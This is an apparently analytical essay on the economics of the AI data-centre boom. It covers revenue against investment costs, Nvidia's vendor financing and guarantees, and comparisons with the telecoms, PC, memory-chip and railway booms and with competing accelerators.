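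Now suppose the equipment returns $30 a year for only the first two years, then $15 a year for the other three because new supply has pushed rents down. The buyer gets back $105 in five years, a poor return of about 2% a year. But the figures for the first three years are identical to those in the table. In year 4 the buyers receive 195 instead of 210, a difference hardly anyone would notice. By year 8 they receive 420 a year instead of 600 and barely cover their purchases.

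During a boom, the gap between spending and revenue is little help in judging whether companies have overinvested, because that depends on how much the equipment earns in its third, fourth and fifth years. Rising rents on H100s and A100s are encouraging, but there are few of those chips, and their rents rose during a shortage. Most of the chips that companies have bought are less than two years old, so they have not yet reached their third year.

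### What final customers pay in 2026

Nobody publishes a reliable total for what final customers spend on AI, and adding up companies' revenue counts the same money several times. If a law firm pays $100 for an AI product, the product's maker pays Anthropic $60, and Anthropic pays Amazon $30, the three sellers report a combined $190 of revenue from $100 of final spending.

Surveys of buyers can have the same problem. Menlo Ventures, another venture firm, put companies' 2025 spending on generative AI at $37 billion, according to *demand and revenue gap*. Companies spent $19 billion of this on applications and $18 billion on infrastructure, including $8.4 billion for access to models. Application firms must have paid part of that $8.4 billion with money from their own customers.

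We start with the two largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, because little of their revenue comes from each other. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter, according to the newsletter A Letter a Day, then $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third. At October's annualised rate of $50 billion, it would take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth. Anthropic took in $33.3 billion in the first three quarters and would take in another $22 billion in the fourth if its revenue grew by 30%.

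Only rough estimates exist for companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Dubach put the whole industry's direct AI revenue at $40–60 billion in 2025, including about $17 billion for those two. The table assumes that the remaining $23–43 billion doubled in 2026.

| | Revenue in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $55bn |
| OpenAI | $35bn |
| Everyone else | $46–86bn |
| Total | $136–176bn |

The third row is little more than a guess. It has to cover Google's and Microsoft's AI subscriptions, Chinese developers, what partners keep when they sell OpenAI's models, and whatever application firms charge above the price of the models they buy. Agrawal's figure of about $100 billion for the application layer is lower than this total, perhaps because revenue has grown so much during the year.

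It also leaves out money that companies earn by using AI rather than selling it. If Meta uses accelerators to choose better advertisements, the gain appears as advertising revenue. A fair comparison must therefore exclude the cost of that equipment too.

### What the equipment costs each year

A better test than Cahn's compares a year's revenue with a year's share of the cost. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz spread $431 billion of capital spending over five years and added 5% interest, for a yearly cost of $108 billion. Earning a 60% margin would require $270 billion of yearly revenue. Tunguz mistakenly put the figure at $180 billion, which would give a margin of 40%.

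The same method works for the whole boom. According to anomalyinvestments in *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, the largest technology companies will have committed about $1.6 trillion to AI infrastructure from 2023 to 2026, and are forecast to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. If about $700 billion of the $1.6 trillion is committed in 2026, and that year's purchases are in place for half the year on average, the companies had an average of $1.25 trillion invested during 2026.

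The table spreads the cost over eight years, to allow for buildings as well as chips, and charges 10% a year on the part not yet written off. It assumes two-thirds of the investment serves AI that companies sell, and the rest serves ordinary cloud services and the companies' own products. The last row assumes 48% of what customers pay goes to computing, as at Anthropic.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
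| Average investment in place | $1.25tn | $2.1tn |
| Depreciation | $156bn | $263bn |
| Cost of capital | $107bn | $172bn |
| Total yearly cost | $263bn | $435bn |
| Share for AI that companies sell | $175bn | $290bn |
| Revenue needed from final customers | $365bn | $604bn |

On these assumptions, final customers pay about 43% of the amount needed to pay for the investment in 2026. This result is fairly robust to the assumptions. If only half of the investment served AI that companies sell, and developers passed 75% of their revenue on to data centres, the amount needed would fall to $175 billion, about the top of the revenue estimate. None of these figures include electricity or staff costs.

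The table already spreads the cost over eight years, so the timing effect can't explain this shortfall. In the earlier example, buyers covered their depreciation every year after the first. Some of the shortfall comes from sites that companies have paid for but not opened, and some from chips training models that will only earn money later. The rest comes from investment that will pay off only if revenue grows.

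How good a bet the investment is depends mostly on whether revenue from final customers keeps growing. It has roughly tripled since 2025. If it tripled again in 2027, it would reach about $470 billion, or 77% of that year's requirement, compared with about 52% if it only doubled. Cahn, who has been sceptical for three years, now sees a clearer way for data centres to earn their money back because of AI coding tools and Anthropic's growth. But customers will have paid only $176–236 billion in 2025 and 2026 together, which is about what Cahn's method requires for the chips of 2023 alone.

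### Whose money covers the difference?

Slok answered that investors in loss-making developers are paying for the chips, but the amounts don't support this very well. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $44 billion a year. Even if all of that had gone to Nvidia, it would have paid for only a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Anthropic has used little of its investors' money so far. Most of the difference comes from the cloud companies, which spend the profits of their older businesses and borrow the rest.

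But the cloud companies are buying partly for customers who have promised to pay later, and those customers may need investors' money to do so. Cahn's *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War* argues that every company in the chain wants the profits from AI while somebody else takes the risk that demand will fall short. Cahn says the largest technology companies had taken on most of that risk. Nvidia took back much of it in 2026.

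### How Nvidia finances its customers

Vendor financing means that a seller lends to, invests in or guarantees the debts of its own customers. It is common in industries with expensive equipment, such as aircraft. It can help a financially sound customer buy sooner, but it can also make weak demand look strong.

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on Nvidia's hardware. At a gross margin of 75%, the hardware costs Nvidia $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit, and owns $10 billion of shares. If the developer then fails, Nvidia writes off the shares, but its overall loss is only the $2.5 billion it spent making the hardware. Nvidia's own investors risk overvaluing the company if they assume the $7.5 billion of gross profit will recur every year.

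Nvidia's best-known deal of this kind was with OpenAI. In September 2025 the companies announced that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia's sales would have been about $25 billion per gigawatt, so its investment would have covered up to 40% of them. The companies never completed that plan, and Nvidia invested $30 billion in early 2026 instead.

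Over the past year Nvidia took part in a record 129 venture deals, up from 49 in 2023 (Dina, 2026, *‘I don’t even need you guys’*, drawing on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*). Those deals made up 27% of the value of venture deals worldwide. Nvidia had also promised $36 billion of backstops to cloud companies. In a typical backstop, Nvidia agrees to rent capacity that a neocloud can't rent to anyone else, which makes lenders more willing to finance the neocloud's chips.

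The next table lists Nvidia's main exposures. The first three amounts are for 25 October 2026 and come from Huxiu's *黄仁勋刚下台，新CEO就做了一个违背祖训的决定* (2026). The last two are for July and come from Tunguz.

| | Amount | Nvidia loses money if |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments to buy parts and manufacturing | $390bn | it can't sell what it makes from them |
| Guarantees, at most | $118bn | partners default |
| Cloud and lease commitments | $102bn | it has no good use for the capacity |
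| Shares in customers | $101bn | the shares fall |
| Unpaid bills | $63bn | customers don't pay |

Tunguz added up similar items for July, without the unpaid bills, and got $581 billion. That total overstates Nvidia's help to customers, because almost half of it was for parts Nvidia was buying for itself. Some of the cloud commitments probably also pay for computing that Nvidia's own researchers use. The value of the shares includes gains, so Nvidia put in less than $101 billion of cash.

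A smaller but clearer sign is that customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July, up from 45 the quarter before. On quarterly sales of $96.2 billion, the extra 15 days amount to a loan of about $16 billion. Tunguz connects the slower payment to a change in who is buying. Sales to the hyperscalers grew by 13% in that quarter, and sales to everyone else by 25%.

Nvidia's revenue continued to shift toward neoclouds, governments and ordinary businesses in the latest quarter. Sales to these buyers almost tripled from a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and rose from about 31% of data-centre revenue to 44%. Hyperscalers can pay from their own profits, but many of these other buyers need outside money.

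### The Ohio guarantee

International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that $105 billion of Nvidia's $118 billion in guarantees supports one project, a data centre in Piketon, Ohio, that OpenAI has leased from SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Nvidia had considered supporting the project with $250 billion. Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia cut the planned support to $120 billion, somewhat more than the amount in its filing.

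This appears to be the 4.25-gigawatt site where Nvidia expects $150–200 billion in revenue from each generation of equipment. At its current operating margin of 67%, Nvidia would make an operating profit of $100–134 billion on the first generation. If OpenAI couldn't pay and Nvidia had to cover the full $105 billion, Nvidia would lose most or all of that profit, though it could recover some of the money by finding another tenant.

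Nvidia replies that $118 billion is the most it could have to pay. It would pay only if a partner defaulted, and it had paid nothing by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The support also takes effect gradually, as the sites are built. Huxiu adds that partners must first raise their own money to build, and that a guarantee lapses if construction runs late. These are sensible protections against an unfinished site, but they don't protect Nvidia if the tenant of a finished site can't pay, which is what critics worry about.

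The fact that the guarantor has paid nothing so far is also weak evidence, because most of the Ohio site hasn't been built yet and guarantors normally pay nothing while money is easy to raise.

### Does Nvidia's money create the demand?

Critics argue that the money goes from Nvidia to its customers and back to Nvidia as sales. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* warns that if Nvidia lends less, cloud companies and developers may have to delay or cut their investment.

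Huang defended the investments in November 2025 by stressing the importance of having Nvidia's chips run all the leading models, according to Fortune's *nvidia blows past revenue targets* (2025). In its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia described a "virtuous cycle" in which more computing produces better models, which bring in more users and profits. By August 2026 Huang was saying that "compute is revenue". He added that one developer had driven the previous year's construction, whereas several were now growing at once, according to Nvidia.

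Anthropic's results fit the virtuous cycle well, but OpenAI's fit it much less. The claim about several developers is only partly true, because OpenAI and Anthropic bring in about 58% of all revenue from final customers, by the estimate above. The industry now depends on two developers instead of one.

Nvidia's support is probably too small to explain most of its sales. Hyperscalers, which don't need the support, accounted for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in sales in the latest quarter. The $101 billion of shares that Nvidia holds, built up over years, is worth less than one quarter's revenue. But support can still make some additional sales possible, because a neocloud that gets a guarantee may be able to borrow several times what Nvidia has put at risk.

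According to the *Journal*, Huang told the finance team that the large cloud companies planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more wafers and memory than it needed. Yet Nvidia said publicly that August that customers wanted more than it could supply. Both could be true if they referred to different products or years. But if the report is right, Nvidia had a motive to finance smaller buyers, because it had already promised to buy the parts and needed customers for the hardware.

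Nvidia has since begun to pull back, which will test the critics' argument. By the end of August it had paused some deals, and in October Huang told neoclouds to get their customers to pay in advance. Kress, who became interim chief executive in November, was already wary of some of these deals, and Huxiu reports that she will support only financially sound companies. A plan to raise more than $500 billion from outside institutions for AI infrastructure had produced only non-binding agreements by November, and the first loans for chips were not expected before 2027.

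Demand seems to be holding up so far. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge* (2026) reports that Kress said in November that demand was accelerating. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January, but customers arranged the money for those deliveries months ago. Orders for late 2027 will be much better evidence of what neoclouds can buy without Nvidia's help.

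If demand did fall, Nvidia would lose money on its investments, guarantees and purchase commitments at once. If its shares in customers lost half their value, partners defaulted on a quarter of the amount it had guaranteed, and a tenth of the parts it had promised to buy were useless, Nvidia would lose about $119 billion. That is less than five months' operating profit at today's rate, but it would have been nearly ten months' worth in late 2025, when Nvidia earned about $36 billion a quarter. The company could survive that loss, though its sales would be shrinking at the same time.

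### Two customers behind the cloud companies' orders

Cloud companies also invest in the developers that buy from them. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which would run on Nvidia's chips. The two investments could supply up to half the money for that purchase. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic.

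These investments have made large gains on paper, and by mid-2026 Anthropic could pay its computing bills from sales. Circular financing is less worrying when the customer has enough income of its own. The larger risk now is that developers have signed contracts to spend far more than they currently earn.

A cloud company's backlog is the revenue that customers have signed up for but not yet paid. Microsoft's was about $625 billion at the end of 2025, with about 45%, or $281 billion, from OpenAI. Oracle's was $523 billion in November 2025, including a contract with OpenAI reportedly worth $300 billion. Anthropic has promised its main cloud partners about $475 billion. OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments total more than $1 trillion, though the figures come from different dates. That is almost ten years of the two developers' combined revenue at its third-quarter rate.

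Current revenue depends on them much less. Wolfe Research, an investment research firm quoted in *demand and revenue gap*, estimated that Anthropic brought AWS about $3.9 billion in 2025, or 3% of AWS's revenue, and would bring in about $25 billion in 2027. That would be about a tenth of AWS's revenue if AWS grows as fast as Amazon forecasts. The estimate probably predates most of Anthropic's growth in 2026, so the true share may be higher.

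Amazon could therefore lose Anthropic's business and remain very profitable, although it would need other customers for its data centres. Oracle is much more exposed, because more than half of its backlog depended on OpenAI, which is still making large losses.

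## Who kept the profits in earlier investment booms?

In earlier investment booms, some suppliers kept their profits for decades and others lost them within a year. Intel and Microsoft earned high margins from personal computers for more than twenty years, while most PC makers earned little. Lucent, the largest maker of telecoms equipment in 1999, was making huge losses by 2001. A single memory-chip maker has gone from record profits to record losses and back. Investors in Britain's railways in the 1840s financed a very useful network but earned about as much as they would have from government bonds.

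### Telecoms: Cisco's margin survived the crash

In 1996 the United States opened its local telephone markets to competition, as internet use was growing rapidly. New carriers borrowed heavily to build networks. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and notes that forecasts of the market were highly inaccurate. Cisco sold the carriers and other businesses equipment for directing internet traffic. Lucent and Nortel sold them telephone and optical systems.

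The figures for Cisco come from its accounts for 2001 and its *2004 Annual Report to Shareholders* (2004).

| Year to July | Sales | Gross margin | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $18.9bn | 64.4% | $2.7bn |
| 2001 | $22.3bn | 49.7% | −$1.0bn |
| 2002 | $18.9bn | 63.5% | $1.9bn |
| 2003 | $18.9bn | 70.1% | $3.6bn |
| 2004 | $22.0bn | 68.6% | $4.4bn |

Cisco's 2001 financial year began in the boom and ended in the bust, so its yearly sales understate how steep the fall was. In the six months to January 2002, its sales were 30% lower than a year earlier, but its gross margin fell only from 63% to 61%, according to Cisco (2002). Net profit fell from $1.7 billion to $392 million. Cisco cut its spending on research, sales and marketing by 17%, but sales fell faster, so that spending rose from 36% of sales to 43%.

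The low margin in 2001 had a different cause, a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory. Parts had been scarce during the boom, so Cisco stockpiled them and promised to buy more. When demand suddenly fell, it had far more than it could use (Cisco, 2001). Without the charge, part of which Cisco later reversed, its margin would have been about 59%.

Cisco's profit passed its 2000 level within three years, but its share price didn't pass its March 2000 peak until December 2025, because investors had paid for growth that didn't happen.

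### Why Lucent did so much worse

Lucent's gross margin had historically been at least 40%. It fell to 9.7% in the year to September 2001 and was 12.6% the year after, according to Lucent's *Annual Report 2002* (2002). Revenue fell by 26% in the first of those years and by another 42% in the second.

Lucent blamed the fall in its margin on charges for unsold stock and on fixed costs that it could no longer spread over enough sales. Suppose a company has $60 of direct costs for every $100 of sales. If all of those costs vary with output, halving its sales leaves the margin at 40%. If half of them are fixed, costs fall only to $45 on $50 of sales, and the margin drops to 10%. Cisco paid other companies to make most of its products, so more of its costs fell when its sales did.

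Lucent had also lent its customers a lot of money, with commitments of $7.2 billion in March 2000, or about 19% of a year's sales, according to the magazine CFO. Other published totals range from eWeek's $5.7 billion to the $8.1 billion in Internet News' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*, probably because they cover different periods and kinds of credit. Cisco had lent about $340 million by May 2000, less than 2% of its sales.

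Many of the borrowers were new carriers with little income. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that Lucent extended $2 billion to one of them, Winstar, and Cisco extended $500 million. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. By that September, customers had drawn $3.0 billion of Lucent's loans. Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion for losses on them, so it expected to lose about 70% of the money.

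Lucent never recovered. Its revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006, when it became part of its French rival Alcatel (Lazonick and March, in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*). Nortel had $4.1 billion of credit commitments at the end of 2000. It lost $27.3 billion in 2001, mostly from writing down companies it had bought at boom prices, and went bankrupt in 2009.

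### Cheap bandwidth for everyone else

The carriers' investors did worst. Nineteen telecoms companies defaulted on about $47 billion of high-yield bonds in the first nine months of 2002, more than half of all such defaults in that period.

The bankrupt carriers' fibre still worked, and it could last for decades. New owners bought the networks cheaply and could carry far more traffic on the same fibre by replacing the equipment at each end. With so much spare capacity, prices kept falling. DrPeering's *What are the historical transit pricing trends?* reports that the American price of internet transit, a connection to the rest of the internet, fell by around 30% a year while traffic typically grew by more than 50%. These are rough figures from conversations at industry conferences, but they explain why carriers gained so little from the internet's growth. If traffic grows by 50% and the price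 falls by 30%, revenue rises by only 5%.

In London, the monthly price of a typical connection fell from $13 per megabit per second in 2008 to a later price of $1.50 on a larger port, according to Fierce Network's *IP transit prices fall sharply*. TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* reports that the lowest price in the most competitive markets had reached $0.03 by 2026. Most of the gain from lower prices went to people who watched videos and to companies such as Google and Netflix, which had not paid to lay the fibre.

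### Personal computers: two suppliers kept the profit

PC makers bought processors from Intel and the Windows operating system from Microsoft, added other standard parts, and competed mainly on price. The table gives results for 2002, a slump year, and the companies' financial years end in different months. Apple was then a small computer maker with its own operating system and processors from other suppliers (Apple 2002).

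| | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 82% | 42% |
| Intel | 50% | 16% |
| Apple | 28% | about 0% |
| Dell | 18% | 8% |

Dell was the most successful PC maker of its time. IBM, whose design other PC makers had copied, lost nearly $1 billion on PCs between 2001 and mid-2004 and then sold the business to Lenovo. Ten years after the slump, Intel's gross margin was 62%, while Lenovo's net profit was about 2% of its revenue.

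Users had bought programs that ran only on Windows and Intel-compatible processors, and developers wrote for the machines most people owned, so a rival needed the programs as well as a better chip or operating system. A shortage can't explain margins that last this long, because Intel had decades to build factories. Anyone could start assembling PCs, however, so competition passed most of the savings in that part of the business to buyers.

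Microsoft's position also depended partly on conduct that a US appeals court found illegal in 2001. Regulators and courts can remove a barrier of that kind.

PC assembly could be a good investment despite its thin margins. Dell needed very little capital because it collected customers' money before it paid its suppliers, and in the late 1990s it reported returns on invested capital of more than 100%.

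Intel eventually lost its high margins, only partly because of cheaper copies of its processors. Phones used chips based on designs from the British company Arm, TSMC's factories overtook Intel's, and AI customers bought accelerators instead. In 2024, Intel had a gross margin of 33% and lost almost $19 billion. Microsoft still had an operating margin of about 45%, although much of its profit by then came from other products.

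### Memory chips: from 52% to −24% in five years

SK Hynix had an operating margin of 52% in 2018, 10% in 2019 and −24% in 2023. It made many more chips in 2023 than in 2018, which doubled its costs, but each chip sold for so much less that its revenue was 19% lower.

Both falls followed the same pattern. High prices encouraged memory makers to expand and customers to build up stocks. Cloud companies in 2019, and phone and PC makers in 2022 and 2023, then began using up those stocks, so memory orders fell faster than final demand for the customers' products. The memory makers' factories were already open, and they kept running them despite low prices. Having only three large makers did not prevent the losses.

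Memory makers' profits fell even though their customers were mostly large, solvent companies that paid their bills. A supplier's profits are therefore not safe just because its buyers are financially sound.

From 2018 to 2023, SK Hynix earned about 40 trillion won in operating profit on 220 trillion of revenue, a margin of 18%. If the business used about 65 trillion won of capital on average, as its balance sheets suggest, the return after tax was about 8% a year, which is ordinary for a risky industry. The company's results for 2018 alone showed a large economic rent, but it mostly disappeared over the full cycle.

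In the present boom, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 alone, twice what it earned in those six years combined. So although its history is good evidence that its margin can fall very fast, it is weak evidence that its average return will again be ordinary.

### British railways: useful, but a poor investment

Relative to the economy, the British railway boom of the 1840s was larger than the telecoms boom. Spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, close to the national government's whole budget. The money came almost entirely from private shareholders, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

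British railways took in £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko (2010) calculates in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that investors were implicitly counting on annual revenue of about £60 million by 1850 or 1852. Revenue in 1852 was £15 million, and investors had put in roughly £250 million by then. If running costs took half the revenue, the rest was a return of 3% a year, about what government bonds paid. People who bought near the top did far worse. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares, first sold at £50, had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20.

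Railway investors in the 1840s were right about the technology but expected it to pay off too soon. In 1905 the railways of Britain and Ireland took in £109.4 million, far more than those investors had expected. Share prices had also collapsed after an earlier railway boom in the 1830s, but the lines attracted the traffic that their promoters had forecast, and patient shareholders did well. That success probably encouraged the much larger mistake of the 1840s.

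Historians disagree about whether investors could have foreseen the poor returns. Odlyzko argues that simple arithmetic with public figures would have shown there was too little traffic. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, finds that investors predicted dividends well in the short term but not further ahead, and that share prices were reasonable given what they expected. On either view, investors could learn little from healthy early dividends about the return on lines that had not yet opened.

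Railway construction also continued long after confidence had gone. Investment in 1850 was higher than in any year before 1845, because companies would rather finish a line and earn a small return than abandon it and earn nothing. The extra lines then competed for the same traffic.

Good figures on railway suppliers' profits are scarce. One American observer predicted at the time that the lawyers would do best, and Odlyzko judges the prediction exactly right. Each line needed an act of Parliament, and the lawyers were paid whether or not it attracted any passengers. Locomotive builders were in a weaker position because the largest railways soon opened their own works, such as those at Crewe and Swindon. In the next big boom, in the 1860s, some building contractors accepted railway shares and bonds as payment. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) compares that boom's "financial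 innovations" with those behind the 2008 financial crisis. One of the largest contractors, Samuel Morton Peto, failed after the bank Overend Gurney collapsed in 1866.

Shippers and passengers gained the most from the railways. Before the railways, coal could cost twice as much a dozen miles from the mine as at the mine, even where the roads were good. The economic historian Gary Hawke estimated that moving the freight of England and Wales without railways in 1865 would have cost an extra 4% or so of national income.

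### Which of these conditions hold for AI computing?

| | What kept rivals out | How fast supply could grow | Who financed the buyers | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | little, for carriers | very fast once the fibre was laid | bondholders and suppliers | decades for fibre |
| Personal computers | programs tied to Windows and Intel | fast | users, from their own income | a few years |
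| Memory chips | costly factories and know-how | two or three years | customers' own sales | a few years |
| Railways | land and Parliament's approval | several years | private shareholders | a century or more for routes |
| AI computing | Nvidia's software and systems; few memory makers | several years for factories | cloud companies' profits, lenders and suppliers | perhaps four to six years for chips |

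Nvidia's position most resembles Intel's. Nvidia's customers have programs written for its chips, and its margin was high before the memory shortage. But a typical PC maker could not have designed its own processor, while Google and Amazon already design their own accelerators, much as the big railways built their own locomotives. The comparison with Intel therefore fits Nvidia's smaller customers better than the hyperscalers. The memory makers' extra profits come mostly from a shortage, as in 2018, and are not protected by customers' software.

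Telecoms carriers had laid far more fibre than they could use even before the crash, whereas customers in 2026 are renting 90% of the six-year-old A100 accelerators on offer. This important difference is real evidence that AI companies have not yet overbuilt, but it doesn't rule out a crash. Cisco was still trying to guard against parts shortages shortly before it had to write parts off, and Nvidia now has $390 billion of purchase commitments of its own.

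Nvidia's support for its customers looks larger than Lucent's relative to sales but smaller relative to profit. Its guarantees of up to $118 billion equal about a quarter of annual sales at the latest rate, compared with 19% for Lucent's loans. Lucent's commitments equaled 18 months of its net profit, while Nvidia earns $118 billion in operating profit in less than five months. Nvidia's largest customers also have profitable businesses of their own, unlike Lucent's customer Winstar.

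The difference in useful life between railways and AI accelerators matters most for buyers. Railway revenue eventually exceeded investors' hopes, but half a century late. An accelerator bought in 2026 will be near the end of its assumed life by 2032, so its owner can't wait for demand to catch up. Only the buildings and grid connections, perhaps a third of a site's cost, last long enough for that.

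Short-lived equipment is partly an advantage for suppliers, because old accelerators are eventually retired, whereas fibre from the 1990s could compete with new fibre for decades. If purchases stopped and every chip lasted six years, a stock spread evenly over all ages would shrink by a third in two years. The real stock is much younger, so it would shrink more slowly and a glut would last longer, though probably not as long as the one in fibre. Users would get cheap computing for a few years, after which someone would have to buy new chips.

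## Can the suppliers' margins last?

The hardware makers' margins will probably stay high through 2027, because most of the factories that could end the shortage open in 2027 and 2028. After that, the memory makers' margins are most at risk, because they depend on the shortage. Nvidia's margin will probably fall more slowly, as its largest customers move work onto their own chips.

Hardware makers can lose profit in ways that affect their customers very differently. Suppose a company sells 100 accelerators for 100 each, and each costs 25 to make.

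| | Price | Unit cost | Units sold | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 25 | 100 | 7,500 | 75% |
| Rivals force the price down | 85 | 25 | 100 | 6,000 | 71% |
| Memory becomes more expensive | 100 | 40 | 100 | 6,000 | 60% |
| Demand falls | 100 | 25 | 80 | 6,000 | 75% |

When rivals force the price down, buyers keep the 1,500 that the seller loses. When memory becomes more expensive, the memory makers get it and buyers save nothing. When demand falls, nobody gets it, and the seller's margin may not change at first.

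### Google and Amazon sell their own accelerators

For years, other companies could use Google's TPUs only by renting time in Google's cloud. In July, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported that Google was turning the chips into a hardware business. By October, Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers and was putting TPU systems in customers' own data centres, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and Crux AI, an infrastructure company, will also offer TPUs.

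Amazon's chip business passed an annual revenue run rate of $25 billion in July and was more than doubling each year, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). The business includes ordinary processors as well as Trainium, Amazon's accelerator. Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027.

Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said in September that Google's TPU business was twice as large as the nearest hyperscaler's AI-chip business (ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026)). If Kurian meant Amazon and counted revenue the way Amazon does, Google's business brings in about $50 billion a year, roughly 12% of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the latest rate. The figure probably excludes the TPUs that Google uses for its own products.

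The most detailed public cost comparison is SemiAnalysis's November 2025 study of Google's Ironwood TPU and Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell system. It estimated that Ironwood cost Google 44% less per chip to own and run than the GB200, and would cost an outside customer about 30% less. After adjusting for Ironwood's roughly 10% lower peak speed, work that costs $100 on Nvidia's system would cost Google about $62 and the outside customer about $78, so the customer would save $22 and Google would earn $16. Peak speed is a crude measure of useful work, however, and both companies have released newer chips since.

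Amazon says its chips saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026). If those customers spent about $6.25 billion, a quarter of July's annual rate, they saved roughly 24% of what they would otherwise have spent. That is close to the estimate for TPUs, but Amazon calculated the saving itself and included ordinary processors.

### Broadcom takes part of the saving

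Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which earns its own margin. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's first direct order from Broadcom at 400,000 Ironwood chips for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip including its share of the rack. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator costs about $50,000 on the same basis. The table uses Nvidia's operating margin from a year ago, 63%, and Broadcom's company-wide margin of about 40%.

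| Per accelerator | Nvidia Blackwell | TPU bought from Broadcom |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Seller's operating profit | $31,500 | $10,000 |
| Parts, manufacturing, research and other costs | $18,500 | $15,000 |

On these figures, Broadcom earns about a third of the profit that Nvidia loses, and the buyer keeps the rest. This split is approximate, because Broadcom's average margin includes a very profitable software business and Google presumably collects something for its design. TSMC and the memory makers earn money on either chip.

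Rival chips can't do much to lower the price of computing while memory is scarce. If there is enough memory for 6 million accelerators and Google builds another million TPUs, other companies can build about a million fewer accelerators. Total computing hardly changes, so rents stay high. Google keeps profit that Nvidia would have earned, and if the two bid against each other for memory, the memory makers gain as well. Limited capacity at chip factories has the same effect. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links Amazon's decision to sell Trainium to its access to capacity at TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's processors.

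So far the effect on Nvidia is hard to see. Its sales to hyperscalers rose from $48.7 billion to $60.1 billion in one quarter, and its gross margin is slightly higher than a year ago. But while chips are scarce, customers will buy Nvidia's as well as their own, so this is weak evidence about what they will do when supply is ample.

Competition may also benefit buyers without showing up in suppliers' gross margins. SemiAnalysis argued that OpenAI had already saved about 30% on its Nvidia equipment without installing any TPUs, because the possibility of switching had helped it get investment from its suppliers. An investment on generous terms can work like a discount, even though the seller records the full price as revenue.

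### AMD and Huawei

AMD has paid heavily to win large customers. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's accelerators, and AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs the equipment, and the last stage also requires AMD's share price to reach $600.

At $600 the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia charged about $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell. AMD's other shareholders would probably accept that cost gladly, since their own shares would be worth more than three times their price before the deal. But the cost suggests that AMD could not win an order of this size on the quality and price of its chips alone.

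Huawei has a protected market in China because American export controls and China's own policies keep out most of Nvidia's accelerators. China provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, but Nvidia's August 2026 forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre accelerators there. Nvidia has lost nearly all of this large market to these restrictions and local rivals, while its margin elsewhere has stayed around 75%.

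Huawei's systems would be harder to sell abroad. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix, which links 384 of its chips, offered almost twice the computing of Nvidia's 72-chip rack but drew about four times the power. The extra power use is tolerable in China, where electricity is plentiful, but unattractive to an American data centre with a limited grid connection. Huawei also depends on Chinese factories that can't yet match TSMC's.

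### Anthropic equips its own data centres

Anthropic plans to bypass the cloud companies for part of its computing. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, partners will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the equipment. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports lease payments of $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. That is about $25 billion a year, or a fifth of what Anthropic owes its suppliers in an average year between late 2027 and 2030.

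The programme threatens cloud companies' margins more than hardware makers'. If Anthropic bought $25 billion of computing a year from a cloud company with AWS's operating margin of 39%, the cloud company would make almost $10 billion in operating profit. Anthropic can save part of that, but its new partners also want a return. If its sales fall, it will also have to pay for idle equipment that a cloud company might have rented to somebody else.

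Broadcom could provide up to $42 billion of financing. It would then earn money from selling the equipment and from lending Anthropic the money to pay for it, but it would also take a risk much like Nvidia's in guaranteeing OpenAI's site in Ohio. A hardware maker still earns its margin when a customer buys from it directly. That margin may even be safer for a few years, because the lease commits Anthropic to particular equipment.

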